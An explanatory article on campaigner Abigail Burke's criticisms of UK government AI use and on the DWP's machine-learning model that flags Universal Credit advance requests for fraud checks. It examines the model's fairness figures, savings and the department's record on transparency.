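# Abigail Burke on algorithms and machine learning in UK welfare and public services

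## Who Abigail Burke is and what she has said

Abigail (Abby) Burke is a technology policy specialist. In 2022 and 2023, when she worked for Open Rights Group (ORG), a British organisation that campaigns for privacy and free expression online, she commented publicly on data protection and the UK government's use of artificial intelligence (AI). Her broadest claim was that UK public bodies were already using AI and automated decision-making in ways that exposed people to error and bias. The welfare system is a good place to check that claim because its decisions affect millions of people, many of whom have little money to fall back on. Since 2022, the department that runs it has also used machine learning (software that finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones) to look for fraud.

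Burke is from Atlanta. She studied economics and international affairs at the Georgia Institute of Technology, then took a master's degree in the Social Science of the Internet at Oxford. She earlier worked in US politics and policy, including at the Carter Center, Congress and the State Department, according to *Meet our Speakers* (2023), published by the UK Internet Governance Forum, a national meeting on internet policy. By July 2023 she was ORG's policy manager for data protection. She is now a senior policy manager in the technology practice of the consultancy Public First. Its staff page describes her as a former ORG programme manager who worked on free expression and privacy.

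Public First gives no date for the move. Burke was still a policy manager in her latest known statement for ORG, on 30 October 2023, so the programme manager title suggests that she stayed for some time afterwards. From the following month, ORG's comments on welfare data and automated decisions came from her colleagues. In November 2023, Mariano delli Santi opposed a plan to let the welfare department obtain claimants' bank information, in Open Rights Group's *DPDI Bill*. In December 2024, James Baker commented on decisions that software makes alone, in Open Rights Group's *Letter to Peter Kyle*. In 2026, Jim Killock, ORG's executive director, criticised government spending on AI in Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*. These positions are theirs and ORG's, though Burke may well agree with them.

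### Automated decision-making and the benefits system

Automated decision-making means using software to make a decision about a person, or to shape a decision that an official then makes. These two arrangements are quite different.

Sometimes the software's output is the decision. In 2020 exam boards in England used an algorithm to produce A-level grades, the school-leaving results on which university places depend. Lord Sales (2023), in *Information Law and Automated Governance*, called it perhaps the best-known algorithmic tool in UK public services up to then. Ofqual, the exams regulator, set the parameters. The boards entered data that included each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils, and the algorithm generated a grade for every student. A student's grade therefore depended partly on how earlier students at the same school had done.

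Other software only picks out cases for staff to look at, as in fraud checks at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). DWP runs most UK working-age benefits and the state pension. Its largest working-age benefit is Universal Credit, which Human Rights Watch's *UK social security plans will harm people with disabilities* (2025) describes as the country's main social security programme. New claimants who cannot wait for their first regular payment may ask for an advance, which DWP recovers in monthly instalments.

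The BBC's *Universal Credit* reported in July 2023 that DWP checks those requests with a machine-learning model, which analyses historical benefits data to estimate how likely a new claim is to be fraudulent or incorrect. A civil servant then investigates the claims with high scores. A month earlier, Tom Pursglove, then a DWP minister, had told an MP in a written answer that the department's analytics identify claims that may warrant closer inspection (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2023).

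Formally, a person decides, but the flag still has an effect because DWP holds the payment until an employee has dealt with the referral. Someone who asked for an advance to buy food has to wait, even if the employee finds nothing wrong and approves it. It is also unclear how far the employee's judgement is independent of the score. DWP told the BBC that it does not tell caseworkers when the model has flagged a case. That should make them less likely to defer to the model, although a caseworker who handles many suspicious cases might be able to guess.

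For this reason, lawyers and campaigners ask whether human involvement is meaningful, not just whether an official is involved somewhere in the process. A decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. For a review to be meaningful, the reviewer must have the information, time and authority to change the outcome, so an employee who approves whatever appears on the screen would not meet that test.

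Fraud detection is only a small part of the automation at DWP. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Justice Council, describes Universal Credit as the first major government service to be "digital by default". It says the benefit relies on a complex set of purpose-built computer systems that work alongside older ones from DWP and other departments. The UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty had gone further and called Universal Credit itself a major automation project.

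DWP is not unusual in using algorithms. By April 2023 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had recorded over 40 algorithms that the executive used to make or inform decisions, a count that Sales cited in his lecture. *Government behind the curve on AI risks*, which the charity published in June 2023, gives examples that include allocating council housing, identifying children who may need to go into care, and compiling police watch lists.

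### From data protection law to AI

Burke's early writing for Open Rights Group (ORG) was about data protection law and its enforcement. ORG published two blog posts under her name in autumn 2022. The first appeared on 18 October, just after the new chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, began scrapping the tax and spending measures in September's mini-Budget. Burke called for another U-turn, on the government's proposed changes to the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that Britain kept after Brexit. In the second, on 28 November, she cited news reports that Qatar's World Cup apps posed serious privacy and security risks, and accused the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, of failing to protect fans.

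The government put a revised version of the proposed changes into the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which ORG nicknamed the "Data Grab Bill". Burke criticised the bill twice in March 2023. The government had paused it while Liz Truss was prime minister and was about to bring it back. ORG and 25 other groups, including trade unions and organisations working on health, migration and racial justice, wrote to the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asking her to withdraw it. Commenting on the letter in Open Rights Group's *26 civil society groups call on government to stop the Data Grab Bill*, Burke called the bill "a power grab by the government". She said it would weaken people's rights over their data and the means of holding companies to account, politicise the ICO, and give the secretary of state new powers in undemocratic ways. She wanted ministers to start again from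 the protections in the GDPR and add to them.

Outside the quotation, ORG also warns about biased decision-making algorithms and the loss of the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Burke does not mention algorithms in her own remarks in the release.

When the revised bill came out the same week, Burke said it looked worse than its predecessor. In Open Rights Group's *Revised Data Grab Bill an even greater threat to privacy*, she objected to the wider power it would give businesses and government departments to "collect, process and re-use our data in new ways". She said the changes would affect everyone, but especially people who were already vulnerable and marginalised.

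This comment comes closer to welfare algorithms than her others on the bill. A model that predicts fraud has to learn from earlier claims, which contain information that people provided to get a benefit. The limits on reusing old records therefore affect which models a department can build. Burke did not make this connection herself, and she gave no example of a department that had misused its data.

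Her next recorded appearance was on 11 July 2023, at the UK Internet Governance Forum in London, where she sat on an hour-long panel called "Data Protection in an AI-Driven World". Lord Allan, a Liberal Democrat peer and former director of policy at Facebook, chaired it. The other speakers were Ana-Maria Cretu, who was finishing a doctorate at Imperial College London on attacks against privacy technologies and machine-learning models, and Georgia Osborn, a research analyst at Oxford Information Labs. The organisers wrote in the programme (UK IGF, 2023) that AI magnifies firms' ability to use personal information in intrusive ways, and noted that the ICO had updated its guidance on AI and data protection that March. The panel was to discuss the risks and possible forms of governance.

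The forum's highlights page (UK IGF, 2023) has recordings of the sessions but no written account of what each speaker argued. The panel therefore shows that Burke was working on AI and data protection by the summer of 2023, but it shows little about her views on government algorithms.

### The Bletchley letter

Burke made her fullest statement on the government's own use of AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had called the summit to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. In an open letter to him, more than 100 organisations and individuals called the summit a missed opportunity. Three bodies coordinated the letter: ORG; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions. Signatories included Amnesty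 International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla, and union federations from Europe and the United States.

The signatories objected to who would take part in the summit and what it would discuss. They said that the government had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI and had involved civil society only selectively, while the companies that build the systems helped to shape the rules. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, published for Connected by Data, includes extracts in which the signatories called the existential risks of advanced AI remote and speculative. They contrasted these with harms that people already felt: dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for a loan on the basis of identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, and predictive policing, which they described as discredited.

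They argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", and did not ask the government to ignore future dangers. Their argument is plausible up to a point, because a state that can find out which algorithms its departments run, and can correct their mistakes, has some of the institutions it would need for more powerful systems. But in the extracts they do not explain how a remedy for an unfair loan decision, for example, would help with a catastrophic failure of a very capable model, and a reader could think both problems serious without thinking that work on one helps much with the other.

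Sunak had given his reasons four days earlier in a speech at the Royal Society, which Computer Weekly covered in *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*. He said that people did not need to lose sleep over existential risk at present, but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it materialised. He also defended a slow approach to regulation, asking how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. The government had put £100 million into a taskforce to examine the safety of AI models.

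In the release that accompanied the letter, Burke said on behalf of ORG that the government had "bungled" a chance at global leadership through the summit's narrow scope and guest list. She criticised the agenda's focus on "future, apocalyptic risks" when government bodies and institutions in Britain were already deploying AI and automated decision-making in ways that were "exposing citizens to error and bias on a massive scale". She found it extremely concerning that ministers had left out people with experience of those harms, along with critical experts and activists, and had let businesses that profit from AI set the agenda. She hoped the government would "democratise the future of AI".

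Her part in the letter is less clear. ORG coordinated it, and the release listed her as ORG's press contact, but no source credits her with drafting the letter. Computer Weekly attributes the phrase about apocalyptic risks to the letter, but in the release the words are Burke's.

Burke's comment differs from the letter in emphasis. The letter's examples range across employers, lenders, the police and large technology companies, while Burke singled out the state as a user of these systems. Her focus on the state makes Sunak's case for waiting harder to sustain. Legislating for advanced models that nobody fully understands may be difficult, but a government can much more easily find out what its own departments are running and set rules for them. However, a two-day international summit was perhaps an odd place to do that, and it did not prevent ministers from tackling the problem at home.

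In her 2023 comments, Burke did not discuss DWP's fraud models, human review, redress or the publication of details about government algorithms. Statewatch's *UK government's AI plans must uphold fundamental rights and democratic values* lists ORG among the organisations that signed a joint statement on some of these issues in June 2023. The signatories asked authorities to disclose what AI they use and how it works, keep an accountable human in the loop, and give people an effective remedy through a specialist regulator.

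The claim about error and bias on a massive scale is also very general. Burke named no department or system and gave no figures. By then it was well established that public bodies were using such tools, as the Public Law Project's register shows. But showing whether the tools were often wrong, or wrong more often about some groups than others, requires evidence from particular systems. One obvious system to examine was DWP's model for Universal Credit advances. When the BBC reported on it that July, DWP had just disclosed plans to pilot similar models in four more areas with high overpayments, and Privacy International and the Child Poverty Action Group were already asking what safeguards it had against bias.

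## The model that checks Universal Credit advances for fraud

DWP built the Advances model in response to fraud against its online service. In 2020 the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament, reviewed the first 18 months of online applications for advances. It found the service vulnerable and reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims, worth between £98 million and £147 million, as Trendall (2026) recounts in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* Advances are hard to protect because they are meant to reach people quickly, which leaves little time to check who is applying.

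According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the tool from December 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) previously required all Universal Credit claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance. Checking everyone this way would be possible but slow, since DWP paid 1.4 million advances in the 2024 to 2025 financial year. These were worth £0.8 billion in total, or roughly £570 each.

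The model lets DWP concentrate on the requests that look riskiest. DWP first used machine learning on advances in 2021–22, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* says DWP began using it to flag requests in May 2022. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says the model now scores almost a million requests a year.

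### How the model handles a request

The Advances model is a supervised binary classifier, which means that it learned from cases with known outcomes and classifies each new request as either high risk of fraud or not. DWP trained it on the characteristics of past claims and the outcomes of earlier requests for advances. DWP does not say in its public record which characteristics the model uses.

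The model can learn only from the fraud that DWP recorded. If staff had checked young single people more closely than everyone else, for example, they would have found more fraud in that group even if the true rate were the same everywhere. The model would then have learned to score young single people as risky. Tech Monitor reported that MPs raised the risk of bias from historical data with Neil Couling, a senior DWP official, who said he shared the concern.

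When someone asks for an advance, the Universal Credit system sends details of the claim to the model, which returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. DWP needs a cut-off to turn that probability into a yes or no. A lower cut-off would catch more fraud but would also delay more legitimate requests. Neither the cut-off nor the number of requests that score above it is on the public record.

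If the score is low and no other fraud check holds up the request, the claimant usually gets the money the same day. If the score is high, DWP holds the payment until an employee approves or declines the request. DWP does not tell staff which cases the model flagged, and it mixes in a random sample of low-risk requests so that staff cannot assume every case is suspicious. DWP says that a claimant who is refused can ask again or appeal in the usual way, and that the refusal does not automatically end their Universal Credit claim.

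The median delay was one day for requests that the model flagged and an employee then approved, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' July 2025 fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. DWP considers this a minimal effect. It probably is for many people, but DWP does not say how long the slowest cases took. The calculation also leaves out any honest claimants whom an employee wrongly refused.

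### Who the model flags

A fairness analysis that DWP produced in February 2024 gives early evidence of who the model flags. The Public Law Project obtained the 11-page document under freedom of information law. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, DWP found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, meaning that chance was unlikely to explain them, but reported "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment".

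Race and sex were not among the four. In evidence quoted by Trendall, Amnesty International later told MPs that DWP could not test the model for bias by race or gender because of how it had designed its data systems.

The July 2025 assessment is fuller and covers advances that the model scored between 1 April 2024 and 31 March 2025. For each group, DWP calculated the share of requests that the model scored as high risk and the share of those referrals that proved correct. DWP counts a referral as correct if an employee refused the payment. It then divided each group's rate by the rate for the largest group in the same category, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. It called a difference "notable" if the ratio was below 0.80 or above 1.25.

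| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
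| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP considered a result good if the two ratios were both above 1 or both below 1. For example, the model flagged people aged 16 to 24 more often than people aged 35 to 44, but employees also refused a larger share of the requests it flagged. For people aged 45 and over, one ratio was above 1 and the other was below 1. The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as the comparison group, but those referrals were correct only 0.58 times as often. DWP concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and said it would retrain it.

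DWP advises caution with the high ratio of 49 for people aged 66 and over. This group made only 0.1% of the requests, and few people of that age can get Universal Credit.

DWP's test of a good outcome is too lenient in at least one case. Couples passed because both their ratios are below 1. But the model flagged couples almost as often as single people, and those referrals were correct only about a quarter as often as referrals of single people. If the model measured risk equally well in both groups, it should flag far fewer couples.

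DWP measured only one of the nine protected characteristics in the Equality Act 2010, which was age. It asks claimants optional questions about the others, but fewer than 70% of the people the model flagged had given usable answers, and DWP requires at least 70% for this kind of analysis. The Act defines race to include nationality, although DWP says that nationality is not a protected characteristic.

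In July 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (2026) wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about an assessment of the model's effectiveness. The latest known fairness figures by group are still those for 2024 to 2025.

### A worked example: nationality

The figures on nationality are hard to interpret. DWP published ratios but not the underlying rates, so the starting rates in this example are invented. Suppose that the model flags 2% of requests from UK nationals, and that 25% of those referrals are correct. Applying DWP's published ratios, the model would flag 4.54% of requests from non-UK nationals, and just over 24% of those referrals would be correct. For 10,000 requests from each group, the results would be:

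| | Referrals | Correct referrals | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK nationals | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| Non-UK nationals | 454 | 110 | 344 |

DWP points out that referrals were equally likely to be correct for both groups (the small gap between 0.97 and 1 was not statistically significant). That is one reasonable idea of fairness, because a flag then means the same thing whatever the claimant's nationality. But the model also holds up legitimate requests from non-UK nationals much more often. The published ratios imply at least 2.27 times as many false positives per request for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, whatever the starting rates.

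This does not yet show that the model is wrong about non-UK nationals. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 requests from UK nationals were fraudulent, and 220 of the requests from non-UK nationals. The model would then have caught half of the fraud in each group, and the extra referrals would reflect a real difference between the two sets of requests. Even then, foreigners might not commit more fraud, because fraudsters lie about their circumstances and some may pose as foreign nationals.

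Suppose instead that each group made 120 fraudulent requests, which also fits the table exactly. The model would then have caught 110 of the 120 among non-UK nationals but only 50 of the 120 among UK nationals, so it would have missed most of the fraud by UK nationals.

Telling them apart requires knowing how much fraud the model misses in each group. DWP already sends a random sample of low-risk requests to its staff, so it has a way to find out. It would have to publish the actual numbers for each group, and the sample would need to be large enough to support conclusions about smaller groups. Someone would also have to check the employees' decisions. If an employee refused an advance because an honest claimant could not produce the right document, DWP's method would count that as a correct referral.

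The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights that EU citizens in the UK kept under the Brexit agreements, looked into possible discrimination by nationality. DWP showed it classified information about the model. In August 2026 the IMA decided to take no further action (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). It was satisfied that the model does not use nationality, or anything similar, as a risk factor.

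That may well be right, but it does not explain the disparity. A model without information about nationality can still flag foreign nationals more often if it uses details that tend to go with nationality. A short address history is a hypothetical example, since DWP keeps the real details secret. The IMA also concluded that EU citizens with protected rights face no increased risk of disadvantage. That is hard to reconcile with a referral rate 2.27 times as high, unless people from outside the EU account for the gap or a check and a short delay do not count as a disadvantage.

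### DWP's defence and its critics

DWP says that using the model remains "reasonable and proportionate". It has a duty to protect public money, so it cannot ignore the fraud, and demanding evidence from everyone would slow down every legitimate request. It says the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraudulent requests as random checks, and that an employee always makes the final decision. This is a good argument against going back to checking everybody, but how strongly it supports the model depends on how much fraud the model stops and how many honest people it flags.

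The comparison with random checks is little help in estimating the second of these. If 1% of all requests were fraudulent and the model were 2.9 times as good as random selection, 2.9% of the requests it flagged would be fraudulent and about 97% would be legitimate. The real fraud rate may be higher. DWP's top estimate for fraud and error in advances, £60 million, is 7.5% of the £0.8 billion it paid out. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, about 22% of flagged requests would be fraudulent and 78% would be legitimate. This is a rough guide, because the £60 million includes honest mistakes and leaves out fraud that DWP stopped before paying.

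How DWP made the comparison is also unclear. DWP says it combined random high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that means half of each, the model could not have done more than twice as well as the sample, since half of the sample would be requests the model had rated high-risk. A figure of 2.9 makes sense only if DWP took the same fraction of each kind of request, or adjusted the results afterwards.

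The direct savings are small. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs from DWP's most senior official, Sir Peter Schofield (2025), puts them at less than £5.0 million over three years. They came from about 7,000 requests that the model flagged and an employee refused, or some 2,300 a year in a service that pays 1.4 million advances. DWP has not disclosed what the model cost to develop and run, and did not answer when Trendall's colleagues at PublicTechnology asked whether the savings exceeded the cost.

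DWP also says the model helped to more than halve advances fraud. According to Schofield, the department estimated this fraud at £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million in 2024–25. The ranges overlap, so fraud may have fallen a lot or not at all. DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances, so it infers both estimates from its wider fraud statistics. However, the random sample it uses to test the model could presumably provide a rough figure.

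Schofield credits DWP's controls as a whole with indirectly preventing much more fraud than the model stopped directly. The model may have deterred some people from trying, but the other controls probably account for most of the indirect prevention.

Caroline Selman, a researcher at the Public Law Project, told PublicTechnology that the small savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. DWP had justified it partly by the size of the fraud problem, but the model has dealt directly with very little of that fraud. Big Brother Watch calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias", which goes further than the published figures support. The results for older claimants and couples suggest that the model overestimates their risk, but the nationality figures have more than one possible explanation.

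Amnesty's criticism that DWP "may have effectively created algorithmic systems that are untestable for discrimination" is harder to answer. DWP's main reply to all these criticisms is the employee's check. A careful employee can stop a false positive from becoming a refusal, whether or not the check would satisfy the legal test for human review. But the check cannot undo the delay, which some groups face more often than others.

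On the published evidence, the model's benefit looks modest. The harm to each person wrongly flagged also looks modest in most cases, but DWP has not said how many people this affects.

That number is public for another DWP tool, an algorithm that picked out Housing Benefit claims for review. In June 2024 the Guardian reported that it had led to more than 200,000 people being wrongly investigated over three years. About two-thirds of the claims it flagged were legitimate. The Advances model probably affects fewer people. If 78% of its referrals were false positives, as in the rough estimate above, it would have wrongly flagged about 25,000 requests over three years, alongside its 7,000 refusals. If fraud is rarer than that estimate assumes, the number would be higher.

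In July 2025 an MP asked DWP whether it collects data on errors and false positives from "algorithmic fraud detection tools". Andrew Western, a DWP minister, replied that the department does not use that term and referred to the new fairness assessment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025).

In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals DWP had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. Lilian Greenwood, answering for the department, gave none of these figures and said that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That may be literally true, since the Advances model sends requests for advances to an employee to check,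 rather than sending whole claims to fraud investigators.

DWP is extending the approach. When NAO staff wrote *Fraud and error* for Civil Service World, it had four other machine-learning models in development and testing. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that in November 2026 DWP was testing a model that picks existing Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making every decision. By March 2025, DWP had already checked 1.15 million claims through the review programme.

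## What the government discloses about its algorithms

Nobody can check Burke's claim about error and bias without information that departments hold, and DWP has released that information slowly. In July 2022 it disclosed in its 2021–22 accounts that it had been trialling a machine-learning algorithm to detect fraud in Universal Credit. By then the Advances model had been flagging live requests for about two months. The Public Law Project believed this was the first confirmation that DWP used machine learning for this purpose. DWP had refused many earlier requests under the Freedom of Information Act 2000 for details of its automation. Ariane Adam, the charity's legal director, argued that without transparency nobody could evaluate the system or tell whether it was reliable, lawful and fair.

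That November, the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine government spending, reported that DWP's work on how its models affected protected groups was inconclusive and unpublished. It warned that this secrecy could erode trust in the benefits system. The committee recommended an annual report to Parliament, but the Public Law Project, a charity, said in *Poor transparency in automated systems erodes public trust, Commons committee warns* that this did not go far enough.

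In June 2023 the minister Tom Pursglove told an MP that DWP had assessed the trials for their effect on equality. He said it had no plans to publish how the algorithms worked or what the trials had found, because fraudsters could use the information. But by October, DWP (2023) had promised in a letter to the committee to include a first assessment in its annual accounts. It repeated the promise to an MP in early 2024, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, and added that its checks had found no areas of concern.

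DWP published its accounts on 22 July 2024. According to the Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, they gave DWP's conclusion that there were no immediate concerns of discrimination, but not the results behind it. DWP said that publishing the results could show fraudsters how the model worked. Yet the next month it released a partly redacted copy of its February 2024 fairness analysis to someone who had requested it under the Act. If the redactions made the document safe to release, DWP could have included the same version in its accounts.

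DWP would not publish its equality analysis even after the Guardian reported the findings that December. According to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2025), minister Andrew Western said the department had weighed disclosure against the need to protect its fraud controls, though he may have been referring to a different document.

The Public Accounts Committee returned to the subject in *DWP Customer Service and Accounts 2023-24* (2025). It asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to share its latest fairness assessment "in confidence if necessary", The Stack reported in *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. DWP published the assessment on 17 July 2025, three years after the accounts that first disclosed the trial.

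### The transparency standard

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a standard form on which public bodies publish descriptions of the algorithmic tools they use. The Government Digital Service launched it in November 2021 as a voluntary scheme, according to the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story*. Few bodies took part, and on 6 February 2024 the government made it mandatory for central departments.

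The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) contains the disclosure rules. They apply to every ministerial and non-ministerial department, and to arm's-length bodies, such as the prison service, that serve the public or routinely deal with it. The rest of the public sector is encouraged, but not required, to follow them.

A department must publish a record of any tool that is in live use or being piloted and that either deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect them. Scoring and sorting cases can count as significant influence even when an official makes the decision. The Advances model clearly qualifies, since one of the policy's examples is a machine-learning score that helps a department decide who can get benefits.

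Each record opens with a short summary. The department then has to name the team responsible, explain why it uses the tool and what alternatives it considered, and describe how the tool fits into the decision, including any human review and right of appeal. The technical sections cover the model, its performance, and the data used to build and run it. The last section covers risks and impact assessments.

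The exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act. Officials are supposed to imagine that someone has requested the complete internal record, then remove whatever they could lawfully refuse to release. Grounds for refusal include national security, commercial confidentiality and the risk that people will game the tool. Under the policy, officials should preferably describe details in general terms rather than omit them, for example by giving the type of data instead of naming each dataset. A department should withhold the whole record only in rare cases, such as when it cannot confirm that the tool exists.

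The government phased in the transparency requirement from March 2024 and asked each organisation to map its tools, according to its *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). DWP was in the first phase. A year after the mandate, there were only 47 records, as Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* reported. The government then added compliance to its guidance on digital spending, according to PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025).

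The register held 125 records, including 12 from DWP, at the latest known count in April 2026. All but nine dated from 2025 or later, according to Trendall. That is a big improvement, but no one can tell how complete the register is without knowing how many tools departments are using.

The requirement is also government policy, not law. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project pointed out to Trendall's colleagues that people can complain if a department misuses an exemption under the Act, but have no equivalent way to complain about an ATRS record. Departments therefore risk "marking their own homework". People could instead request the missing details under the Act and complain if the department refused, but that can take more than a year.

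### What the Advances record tells a claimant

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published its record for the Advances model on 16 December 2025, 22 months after the mandate. A claimant can learn from it roughly how the model works, who makes the decision, and that they can appeal against a refusal. DWP also gives the typical delay, says that no outside company was involved, and links to its fairness assessment.

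DWP withheld 17 fields under section 31 of the Act, which covers information that could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. Some of these could plausibly help a fraudster, such as the datasets and the model's architecture. But it is odd that DWP withheld the model's name, since the record is titled "Universal Credit Advances Model". It is also odd that DWP withheld how often it uses the model, since the same record gives the number of advances it pays each year.

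DWP gave the section number each time but did not give reasons. The policy allows a brief label, although its fuller example explains why disclosure would be against the public interest. DWP entered "N/A" for staff training, even though it describes the employee's decision as the ultimate safeguard. Under impact assessments, it linked to the fairness assessment and repeated its view that concerns are minimal. It did not mention its data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks of using personal data. It had already given redacted copies of that assessment to several people.

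Claimants also cannot find out from the record whether the model flagged their own request. The ATRS describes tools, not individual cases, so a fuller record would not solve this. Selman wants public bodies to tell people when an automated tool has played a part in a decision about them, because otherwise they may not know they have rights to exercise.

### What outsiders managed to find out

The best evidence of how DWP handles requests for information is Currie and Spring's *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (2025), from the University of Edinburgh. It examines 51 requests about DWP's use of data and automation to find fraud. All of them came from WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that publishes requests and the replies, so DWP may have handled requests made elsewhere differently.

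| Period and main subject | Requests | Answered in full | Answered in part | Refused | Information not held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–22, data matching and risk analysis | 21 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 2022–23, the Advances model | 12 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 2023–25, newer models and bias | 18 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

DWP answered only seven requests in full. It fully answered none of the 12 made during the period when most people were asking about the Advances model. The requests still produced 44 internal documents, from which the researchers learned that DWP had agreements to obtain data from bodies such as the Land Registry and the Home Office. They also identified the subjects of four newer models: undeclared partners, self-employed earnings, housing and undeclared capital.

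How much people learned depended partly on their persistence. DWP refused to give two people its data protection assessment of the Advances model, but gave it to two others after they complained to the ICO. One of those requests lasted from July 2022 to September 2023. DWP later gave a third person a version with far fewer redactions. Morgan Currie said at an event held by mySociety, which runs WhatDoTheyKnow, that the Information Commissioner had warned DWP in 2023 that it risked being in contempt of court for failing to release details.

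DWP also used the section 31 exemption to refuse a request for its data strategy, then released the document in full after an internal review. This suggests that DWP sometimes claims the exemption before looking closely at what disclosure would do.

In 2021 Foxglove, which brings legal challenges over technology, began a separate three-year inquiry with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People. A DWP fraud algorithm appeared to target disabled people unfairly, and they hoped to challenge it in court but did not find the evidence to do so. According to Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, caseworkers received a random mix of high-risk and low-risk cases, did not see the scores, and appeared to make every decision themselves. Foxglove concluded that, to the best of its knowledge, the algorithm's decisions were not causing unfair fraud investigations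 of disabled people.

Foxglove's conclusion counts in DWP's favour, especially as Foxglove had wanted to take DWP to court. But Foxglove relied at least partly on DWP's own account, and its conclusion concerns what happens once a caseworker has the file, not how often the algorithm gives disabled people high scores. Foxglove does not name the tool, and it still suspects that other DWP algorithms treat disabled people unfairly.

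Foxglove said that DWP should have published these facts before introducing the algorithm. That would also have been in DWP's interest, since the facts were reassuring and not publishing them helped sustain three years of suspicion.

Big Brother Watch was much more critical in its July 2025 report, *Suspicion by Design*. It found that DWP had gone to court to keep details of the Advances model's data risks secret, and was withholding some information it had previously disclosed. DWP treated the programming languages it used as too sensitive to release. The group also looked at Targeted Case Reviews, in which DWP uses automation to select people and then checks their existing Universal Credit claims. One man said that the demands for evidence had put him under serious psychological strain, and that DWP's failure to explain them had made it worse.

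The report's criticism that DWP was failing to publish details is now partly out of date. DWP published its fairness assessment shortly after the report came out, and the ATRS record appeared five months after the report.

### Does disclosure help fraudsters?

DWP's main argument for secrecy is that fraudsters would use the information, and it is right about some of it. To take an invented example, if the model gave a higher score to requests that use a newly opened bank account, a fraudster who knew this could use an older account. Someone who also knew how much weight the model gives to each detail, and the cut-off for a high-risk score, could try out made-up claims until one scored low enough. The danger is plausible, because Currie and Spring note that in 2019 DWP saw people on social media sharing advice on how to commit advances fraud.

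Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny* reports Amnesty International's reply that these systems often rely on characteristics such as race or disability, which people cannot change in order to cheat. That reply is weak for an online service, where a fraudster can lie about a characteristic. The National Audit Office has said that fraudsters are more likely to claim to be over 25, because the payment is higher. If they knew that another age attracted less suspicion, they could give that one.

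Knowing the model's error rate, for example that most flagged requests were legitimate, would not tell anyone how to avoid a flag. DWP nevertheless used section 31 to refuse a request for this rate. It has since disclosed how few flagged requests its employees refused. That already reveals much about how little the model stops, which weakens any argument that releasing the error rate would lead more people to attempt fraud.

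Publishing equality results could help fraudsters slightly. For example, the model was much less likely to flag people who reported an illness, so a fraudster might decide to report one. Knowing this is not very useful, because an average for a large group does not show which details lowered the scores, and retraining may change the pattern. DWP evidently thought the risk was acceptable when it published the figures. Confirming that a tool exists reveals even less, and might deter some people from attempting fraud.

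There is no sign so far that greater openness has led to a general rise in fraud. In October 2026, DWP told Parliament that benefit fraud was 2.2%, its lowest level since the pandemic. That figure covers all benefits, so it could hide a small increase in fraud involving advances.

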